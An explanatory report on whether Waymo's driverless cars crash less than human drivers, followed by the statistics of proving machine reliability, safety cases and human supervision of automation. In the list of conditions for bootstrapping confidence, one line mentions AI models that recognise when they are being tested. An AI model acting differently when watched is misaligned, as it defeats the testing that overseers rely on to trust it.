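Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers on similar city streets, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Nobody can establish this for other robotaxi companies, because they don't publish how far their cars drive. The evidence on Waymo comes mainly from the company itself and from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers.

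### Building a fair comparison

Comparing crash rates based on raw reports would make robotaxis look far worse than they are, because robotaxi companies have had to report minor crashes that human drivers often don't. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021, and until June 2025 this included very minor incidents. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside as it turns into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report it even then. The safety administration estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property, and about 32% of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police.

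Researchers can correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, or by removing from the robotaxi total the incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported. They can also count only severe crashes, such as those that set off an airbag, because these are easier to identify in both sets of records. That leaves fewer crashes, so the result is less precise.

A fair comparison also has to cover the same kinds of roads. Waymo was slow to take passengers onto freeways, so both IIHS and Waymo leave freeways out of the crash data for human drivers. Crash rates also differ between cities, and between a city's centre and its suburbs.

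A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's record is like a single driver's, because it includes only the company's own miles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes instead of vehicles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. IIHS and Waymo both count crashed vehicles, including those in crashes that the other driver caused.

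### The insurers' study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by IIHS in July 2026, is the most important independent comparison. It examined federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles with no human driver. The researchers had to discard most of the 1,692 records. Of these, 715 were duplicates, often because two companies had reported the same crash. They excluded almost a quarter of the remaining 977 incidents because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or they did not consider the event a crash. Two more had no usable description.

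The researchers then read the descriptions of the other 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both groups. Waymo's cars were driverless in 64 of these 159 crashes. For human drivers, the researchers used police records and federal mileage estimates from the same urban areas.

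| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

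The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. At the human crash rate in each city, people driving Waymo's miles there would have had about 192 crashes in total, three times as many as Waymo's cars had. Because this comparison uses local rates, the reduction does not come from Waymo driving mostly in easier cities.

The Austin figure means very little because it is based on only two Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over the same distance. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been almost half the human rate.

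The study's weakest point is the judgement about which crashes people would report. Teoh and colleagues checked it against notes of police involvement, which appeared in 16% of the incidents they had rejected, 42% of the uncertain ones and 68% of the clearly reportable ones. They took this to mean that their method was conservative, because many of the crashes they counted had no recorded police involvement. But the same percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Police may have come to some of these only because a robotaxi was involved.

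Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, got a similar result by having an AI model apply a comparable test to the federal reports. The model classed 27% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 22% in the IIHS study. Jang also found that companies' written descriptions often omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. In 46% of the reports that named a police agency, the description did not mention the police and the model classed the crash as not reportable.

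These problems could shrink Waymo's advantage but seem unlikely to eliminate it. If the number of reportable crashes rose by about 13%, the same proportion as from 159 to 180, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% below the human one. The gap would close only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 130 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they excluded as too minor.

### What kinds of crash the cars avoid

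The types of crash also suggest that the difference is real. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes, which are usually the driver's fault. They rear-ended other cars 91% less often, although this figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the confidence interval includes no difference. The study had only three reportable crashes involving cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers around them.

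Jang compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company. A smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes involved a single vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The mix of crash types can't show who crashes less often, but this is what one would expect of cars that are good at avoiding their own mistakes and less able to avoid other people's.

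Some critics suspect that robotaxis cause rear-end crashes by stopping unexpectedly. Both comparisons count such crashes against Waymo, regardless of fault, and its cars still did no worse than human drivers overall. If their braking does cause extra crashes, they avoid enough others to make up for it.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo has published its own comparisons with human drivers for several years. Its 2025 study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered 56.7 million driverless miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The team found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark, but there were so few cases that the confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%. The biggest difference was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles.

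Waymo's latest figures, released in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles up to the end of June in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo shows the confidence intervals on a chart without printing the numbers, so the intervals below are estimates based on its totals.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
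|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. The figure for serious injuries is the most striking, but it is also the most sensitive to missing cases, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it and sets the case aside as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three missed cases would double the total, though the reduction would still be about 90%.

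Rear-end crashes now account for almost half of the injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in 48% fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers would have been, compared with 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 93% fewer involving pedestrians.

### Why the estimates differ

IIHS's figure of 68% is lower than Waymo's 82% partly because it includes minor collisions. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, but the close match with Waymo's figure is partly a coincidence, because the two used very different human benchmarks.

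Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. IIHS leaves the human rate unadjusted and instead excludes Waymo incidents that its researchers judged the police would probably not have heard about, such as when someone complained of pain but left the scene.

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* argues that robotaxis are probably even safer than Waymo's figures suggest, because people leave so many crashes unreported. Waymo already corrects for this in its injury-crash comparison, so adjusting for it again would count it twice. The argument is partly valid for airbag and serious crashes, where Waymo makes no such correction, although people probably report a larger share of those.

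The choice of streets affects the human benchmark more than the correction for unreported injuries does. IIHS compared Waymo's cars with drivers across each urban area, and San Francisco's includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Waymo uses county records and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. As a result, its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for only a small part of that gap.

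Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a car that operates mostly in the city centre should be compared with people who drive there. But it requires more modelling, which outsiders have to check. IIHS's benchmark is simpler, but it probably makes human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they are.

This may be one reason why Waymo's advantage there looked so small. Another may be that the human record is missing minor crashes. Injury crashes made up 53% of the human total in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if a smaller share of minor collisions were reported to the police in San Francisco. By IIHS's figures, Waymo's injury crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix, although Waymo had only a handful of injury crashes in each city.

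The airbag figure is probably the best single estimate, because it needs no correction for unreported injuries and airbag deployment is unambiguous. It still depends on how Waymo weights neighbourhoods, but IIHS found a large reduction without that weighting.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it submits its crash reports to the federal government and lets anyone download the data behind its calculations. IIHS also reached a similar conclusion by another method. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because IIHS used Waymo's mileage figures, the only ones available, and relied on crash descriptions that Waymo wrote. An audit of the mileage would remove one of the few ways both comparisons could be wrong together.

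Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers' crashes. That is true, and IIHS makes the same complaint. This is a reason for more caution about the exact figure, but only very large errors, mostly in Waymo's favour, could reverse the result.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, well below the sober, attentive driver used in Waymo's own release tests. A machine could beat that average and still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a robotaxi safe. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect safety on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The overall average is the right benchmark for a city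 deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, but a sober passenger choosing between a robotaxi and driving home would need a comparison with sober drivers.

The human average also includes old cars, so a tougher comparison would use only newer models, which usually have better safety features. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re tested this with insurance claims from about 25 million driverless miles. The driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. So the age of the cars explains little of the difference, although driver assistance has continued to improve since 2021.

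Robotaxis often drive empty, which also makes their injury rates look better against those of human drivers. About half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's reportable crashes had nobody in them, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates the effect for driverless cars of all companies. Someone was injured in 28% of their more serious crashes, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

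When a car drives empty, nobody inside can be hurt. This is a real public health benefit, but it distorts injury figures as a measure of how well the software drives. The airbag figures help separate these effects, because Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries.

Empty cars also add traffic, which could cancel some of the benefit. At Waymo's current injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries increased. The calculation is less favourable when a robotaxi replaces a train journey or makes a trip that nobody would otherwise have taken, because any crash then adds to the total.

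### Deaths, other roads and new software

There is too little data to tell whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would have had only about one in that distance. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths alone. It has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that Waymo's cars would cause fewer deaths, but Waymo designed the test of its own software.

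Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The comparison uses human drivers in the same places, so it is fair for the kind of driving Waymo does, but it doesn't cover country roads or significant snow. It includes five of the 15 cities where Waymo now operates. Waymo has offered freeway rides to the public, but it leaves freeway miles out of its figures because there are too few for a reliable comparison.

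Human and Waymo driving are also not fully matched within the domain. For example, human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage records do not show when people drive. In IIHS's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, the comparison slightly understates their safety relative to human drivers.

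Waymo's record also combines many versions of the software, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. Recent versions account for more of the miles, since the fleet has grown quickly, and the steady results suggest that Waymo's process for approving releases has worked so far. But one bad release could go unnoticed in the average, and the record cannot show that the next release will be safe.

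### The companies that don't publish their mileage

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS counted 41 reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, including 38 in its last year of driverless operation. IIHS could not tell whether that record was good or bad because it did not know how far Cruise's cars had driven.

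Waymo's safety record does not show that other driverless systems are safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The exact ratio matters little, because no one runs a large robotaxi service on this software and a test track differs from city streets. But the system is clearly less safe than Waymo's, even though both are Level 4.

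Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its monthly mileage, broken down by place and by whether a human was supervising. They also want crash reports to distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. These changes would place little burden on the companies, since they already know how far their cars drive. Researchers would also no longer have to read every crash description by hand, which the IIHS team considers unsustainable as fleets grow. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

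### Breaking rules without crashing

A car can break traffic rules repeatedly and still have an excellent crash record. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses and driven into closed construction zones, and most of these mistakes did not cause a collision. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may cause serious harm without hitting anyone, but a crash comparison would not include that harm.

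Suppose a driverless car meets an unusual situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a school bus, once every 100,000 miles. If it always handles the situation wrongly and crashes one time in a hundred, that adds one crash every ten million miles, and each crash could kill a child. In IIHS's study, this would have raised Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 1.38 crashes per million miles, an increase too small for anyone to notice, even though the software fails every time.

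Waymo argues that its crash rate would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle the difficult situations that human drivers face. This is a good argument for common dangers, such as another driver running a red light, because a fleet this size meets them regularly. It is weaker for rare situations and for those in which other people usually prevent the crash. Human drivers also break traffic rules, but a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car running it, while one driver's bad habit affects one car. Regulators therefore have a reason to act on a pattern of violations before it shows up in the crash rate.

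## How much evidence justifies the next step?

A machine with an excellent record can still have an undetected, dangerous fault, so whoever approves the next step needs to know how high its failure rate could be after a given number of successes. If the machine has never failed, a short formula gives the answer.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a machine fails each trial with probability p, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If that number is tiny and the machine has passed all n trials anyway, its true failure probability is probably lower than p. To exclude p with confidence C, testers need enough clean trials that

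(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is almost exactly −p, so n must be at least about 3/p.

If a robot arm must succeed at a task 99.7% of the time, p is 0.003, and the arm needs about 1,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the testers need about 1,600 trials in total to make the same claim.

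As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that a machine worse than the limit would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this machine has a 95% chance of being good enough, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Good machines can also fail the test. An arm that fails one time in 3,333, ten times better than required, would still fail at least once in 1,000 trials about a quarter of the time.

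In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 mph (Strigini, 2021). Some of the comparisons they considered would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before companies released the cars.

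Waymo's cars have almost certainly covered more than 275 million driverless miles, since the company's published total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. But Waymo does not meet the test, which allows no deaths over that distance. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo could hardly have prevented this, but the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes such deaths too. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The human rate also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's total comes mostly from city streets.

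Waymo's mileage does not refute Kalra and Paddock either. The company accumulated most of those miles while carrying passengers, so it did not have this evidence when it decided to remove the driver.

For an aircraft function that is allowed to fail catastrophically at most once in a billion hours, the formula requires about three billion hours without such a failure. Ten thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to reach that total.

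### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, looked for a way around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered an even stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running a single copy of such a system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

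Instead of testing the final version of a program, programmers could perhaps extrapolate from how its failure rate fell as they fixed bugs, but finding enough bugs could still take too long. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% over the first six repairs. Even if that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

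Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. This would work if the versions failed independently, as an airliner's duplicate channels are meant to, but people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Suppose two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure and could wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Experiments therefore cannot establish independence at the level an airliner needs, although they can disprove it.

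Testing is more practical for systems that seldom have to act. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second. If a program received only one input a day and testers could run each one in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 1.3 years. British nuclear regulators ask for statistical tests as part of the evidence for protective systems in power stations. These systems usually have less extreme reliability targets because each is only one of several layers of defence.

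Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, also published a paper on the limits of testing in 1993. They revisited it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) and found that its basic conclusion still held. They had caricatured aviation's approach as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and then adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They thought a society that wants such systems should either accept them with limited confidence or start with a less strict target, and openly treat this as a political decision about risk.

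They thought the limit varied from system to system. Readers often cited them as saying that nobody could demonstrate a failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 per use, but they had never proposed such a number. The failure probability that people can demonstrate depends on how complex the system is and what evidence they can feasibly collect.

### What fills the gap

Engineers fill the gap with other kinds of evidence, but each has a weakness. Redundancy protects well against worn-out parts but much less well against design mistakes that the backups share. Careful development makes mistakes less likely, though Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry has collected little hard evidence of how much less likely. Careful development has also failed badly in expensive, thoroughly checked systems. Early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing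 to start properly, and the first Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including those no tester would think of. But the specification may be wrong, and in 2011 nobody was counting how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Simulation can supply the huge number of trials the formula requires, but as the number grows, errors in the simulator become the main source of doubt. For example, a billion simulated miles provide no evidence about how a car handles roadworks if the simulator doesn't include them.

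It is often easier to limit the damage a failure can do. Keeping a rover away from cliffs or leaving extra distance between two spacecraft lets engineers accept a higher failure rate, even though the machine is no more reliable. They may be able to show within weeks that it meets this looser limit.

### Counting what people already know

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything people knew before the first trial. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a prior, a set of probabilities for how often the machine might fail, which an assessor updates as results come in. But a full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail about a new machine. If the assessor fills in the detail with a convenient guess, the guess can determine the answer without anyone noticing.

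Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others developed, avoids most of this guesswork. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

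For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a driverless car is at least 100 times safer than the human average. The most pessimistic prior gives a 90% probability that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% probability that it is slightly more dangerous than the human average. The more dangerous car would have only about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while the safer car would almost certainly do so. A record of 69 million miles without a death therefore reduces the 10% to about 5%, and the assessor reaches 95% confidence after a quarter of the 275 million miles.

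The saving depends entirely on the 90% confidence, which hardly anyone could justify for a new driving system. The method's main benefit is that it makes this assumption explicit, so other people can challenge it.

### Using one safe period to justify the next

An operator can decide on the next step without knowing that a machine will be safe for its whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask the more modest question of how likely the fleet is to get through the next limited period without a mishap.

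Imagine a port whose driverless trucks have completed 10,000 trips without a mishap. Before the first trip, the operator had good reasons to be 82% confident that the trucks had no dangerous design fault. The remaining 18% is the chance that they had one, whether it causes mishaps often or rarely. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have shown up already, and one that almost never causes them is unlikely to cause one soon. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, which had about an even chance of staying hidden for 10,000 trips.

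The probability that the trucks have this fault and still complete the first 10,000 trips without a mishap is 18% × ½, or 9%. Adding the 82% chance of no fault gives a 91% chance of a clean record. The probability that the fault stays hidden for the first 10,000 trips and then causes a mishap in the next 10,000 is 18% × ½ × ½, or 4.5%. Given the clean record, the chance of a mishap in the next 10,000 trips is therefore 4.5 ÷ 91, or about 5%, so the operator can be about 95% confident that those trips will be free of mishaps.

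If those trips also go well, the operator can make another 20,000 at the same level of risk or another 10,000 at a risk of about 3%. The initial confidence needed depends on how far ahead the operator wants to look:

| Next period, compared with past safe operation | Initial confidence needed for 90% assurance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 94% |
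| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Past operation provides much of the evidence for a short step but almost none for a very long one. To justify a very long step, the operator must have been nearly as confident at the start as at the end.

Airlines expand the use of a new aircraft type in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a successful type may make hundreds of millions of flights, while there might be only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those test flights are too few to support a prediction for the type's whole life, but they may support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Experience from those six months can then support a prediction for a larger fleet.

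The calculation measures the next period in trips or miles, so a growing fleet reaches the end of that period sooner. If the calculation allows five times as much future operation as past, one safe year covers the next five for a fleet of constant size, but only about the next year and a half if a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a company could increase production in smaller steps to keep this margin from shrinking too far.

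Their argument depends on several conditions:

- The machine and the way people use it must stay the same.
- Past trips must be a fair sample of future ones, so a safe summer is poor evidence about winter. The same problem arises with AI models that recognise when they are being tested.
- Mishaps on different trips must be roughly independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts this for successive miles of driving.
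- There must be no mishaps. In this model, a single one destroys all the confidence.

The operator also needs a real chance that the machine has no dangerous fault. This is plausible for a truck with a simple emergency brake in a closed mine, but not for a car on public roads that relies on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing "no fault" with a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the next period. In their example, a company that is 80% confident its car meets this standard, and will accept a 10% risk of a mishap, could run one car for a month and then three cars for the next month. The approximation breaks down as the fleet grows, because even an acceptably safe car will eventually have a serious crash.

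The 5% risk in the port example applies to one period. An operator who accepts it ten times in a row may take a much larger total risk, up to 18%, which was the operator's original doubt about the trucks. The earliest trips are also the least certain because no record supports them. On a public road, other people share that risk without having agreed to it.

### Phases for robots on the Moon

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* proposes a more practical procedure, with four phases for handing control to robots on the Moon. It draws on cars, aircraft and earlier space missions.

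| Phase | Who controls the robot | What the team must have before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 0, ground testing | Engineers test it in simulation and on physical models | Expected results for each task |
| I, remote operation | A person on Earth, while the software monitors, predicts and suggests | Enough trials, with results that match the ground tests |
| II, supervised autonomy | The software, one task at a time and then in combination, while a person approves plans and can stop it | Enough trials, with results that match the human operator's |
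| III, full autonomy | The software, with occasional human monitoring | New trials if the environment or the algorithm changes |

The team first lists everything the robot has to do. For an arm, this includes single actions such as gripping a container, combined ones such as gripping and moving it, and decisions such as what to do after a missed grip. Each item needs its own trials. Since Phase II repeats the work of Phase I at the same site, the team can compare the software's performance directly with a person's and investigate any difference.

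The paper sensibly bases the required number of trials on how much harm a failure could do, but its statistics are weaker than they look. It uses a standard sample-size formula based on a margin of error. For its example, a demonstration called LUNAR BRIC, it sets a minimum of ten trials per task and calculates that ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% around an assumed small positioning error. That interval measures how precisely the team would know the average error, not how often the arm would drop its load. By the zero-failure formula, ten trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 26% with 95% confidence.

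Ten may still be enough for this demonstration. The arm is fixed to a stationary lander, the autonomous trials start after the main mission is complete, and no astronauts will be nearby. Ten would be far too few for an arm working beside a crew, and the paper suggests a much stricter threshold for more critical work, such as 99.7% success.

A certificate covers only one environment. If a second rover arrives, the first has to prove again that it can drive safely, although its arm may need no new trials. Moving to another site, or adding a habitat or astronauts, also requires a review. The paper proposes giving some "credit" for earlier certification, but doesn't say how to calculate it.

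### How much old evidence is still worth

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to calculate this credit. According to the paper, assessors tend to either reuse old evidence in full or discard it all. Its method instead starts from how confident an assessor is that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones.

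In one example, a car has driven through winter without a failure and must show that it is safe in summer. Weather and traffic data make an assessor 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving situations in either season, and wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 in summer. With 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter evidence, confidence in that summer claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 89.9%. The winter situations add about as much confidence as 120 summer situations would.

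More winter driving would help less and less, because no amount of it can show whether summer driving is as safe. The numbers come from one made-up case, but the same limit would apply whenever evidence from one setting is used to justify a step in another and it is uncertain how the two compare.

Only the season changed in that example, whereas a software update changes the machine itself. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave that problem to future work. On a strict reading, every update resets the count of clean trials to zero. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death, split equally among 11 versions of its software. Each version has 25 million miles, which is only enough to rule out a death rate about 11 times the human average or higher.

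The strict reading is usually too harsh, because most updates leave most of the behaviour unchanged. Bishop and colleagues accept that if engineers can show convincingly that an update makes the machine no less safe, they can count the old miles as if the new version had driven them. But retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour anywhere, so engineers would need extensive testing to show that the new version is no less safe. Even a repair made after an accident may not make the system safer. Bishop and colleagues warn that a machine-learning system's failure rate could rise and fall with successive repairs without clearly improving.

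A company might reply that its record shows that its process for approving updates works, however individual versions performed. That is a fair argument, but each update then counts as only one trial. Twenty updates without a dangerous one rule out only a process in which more than about one in seven approved updates is dangerous.

This gives companies a reason to release new software in stages. Running a new version on a few cars first lets them collect some evidence about it while a mistake can do only limited harm. A common fault may appear within days, but a rare one probably won't appear until most of the fleet has the update.

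### How a safety case can mislead

No single calculation covers all this evidence, so companies combine it in a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, describes what such a case should contain. The case starts with a broad claim, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in a particular city. The company divides this into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. It might use proof for an emergency brake, simulation for rare encounters, track tests for the most dangerous ones and a road record for ordinary driving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows how conservative Bayesian inference can fit into this structure by combining prior confidence with test miles to support a claim about the failure rate.

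A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. Its evidence may look varied but depend on a shared assumption. If engineers use the same list of hazards to design their simulations and their track tests, a hazard missing from the list will be missing from both. Small doubts also add up. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true, and the company is 95% confident in each, it can be only about 77% confident that all five are true.

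The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which makes them less likely to look for reasons to doubt it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that those responsible had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. They took that record as a reason not to look for faults, although the design had contained a serious fire hazard for decades.

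UL 4600 addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to keep checking the safety case against what happens in service, including crashes, near misses and other warning signs. For example, if a safety case assumes that cars will recognise closed lanes, the company can count how often they drive into one and correct the case before anyone is hurt.

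## Can a human supervisor take over in time?

A person who supervises a reliable machine often cannot take over in time, because the machine gives them little practice and little reason to pay attention. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more it may depend on its human operator. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants, but its argument applies equally to pilots and to safety drivers in test cars.

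### Why a better machine makes the job harder

Designers who think operators are unreliable try to automate the operators' work. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include taking over when the automation fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant has just been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

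Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if a computer makes decisions faster and better than a person, the person can't check them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

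The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running plants by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skill. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators would almost never have to intervene.

### What experiments have found

Psychologists call it complacency when people pay too little attention to a machine because it is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Both can affect experts, and telling people to concentrate does not reliably prevent either. On the space station, frequent requests for approval seem to have encouraged complacency.

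Researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They measured performance with a rank correlation, which is +1 if people always did better with more automation and −1 if they always did worse. The average correlation was +0.51 while the machine worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. More automation also tended to leave people less aware of what was going on.

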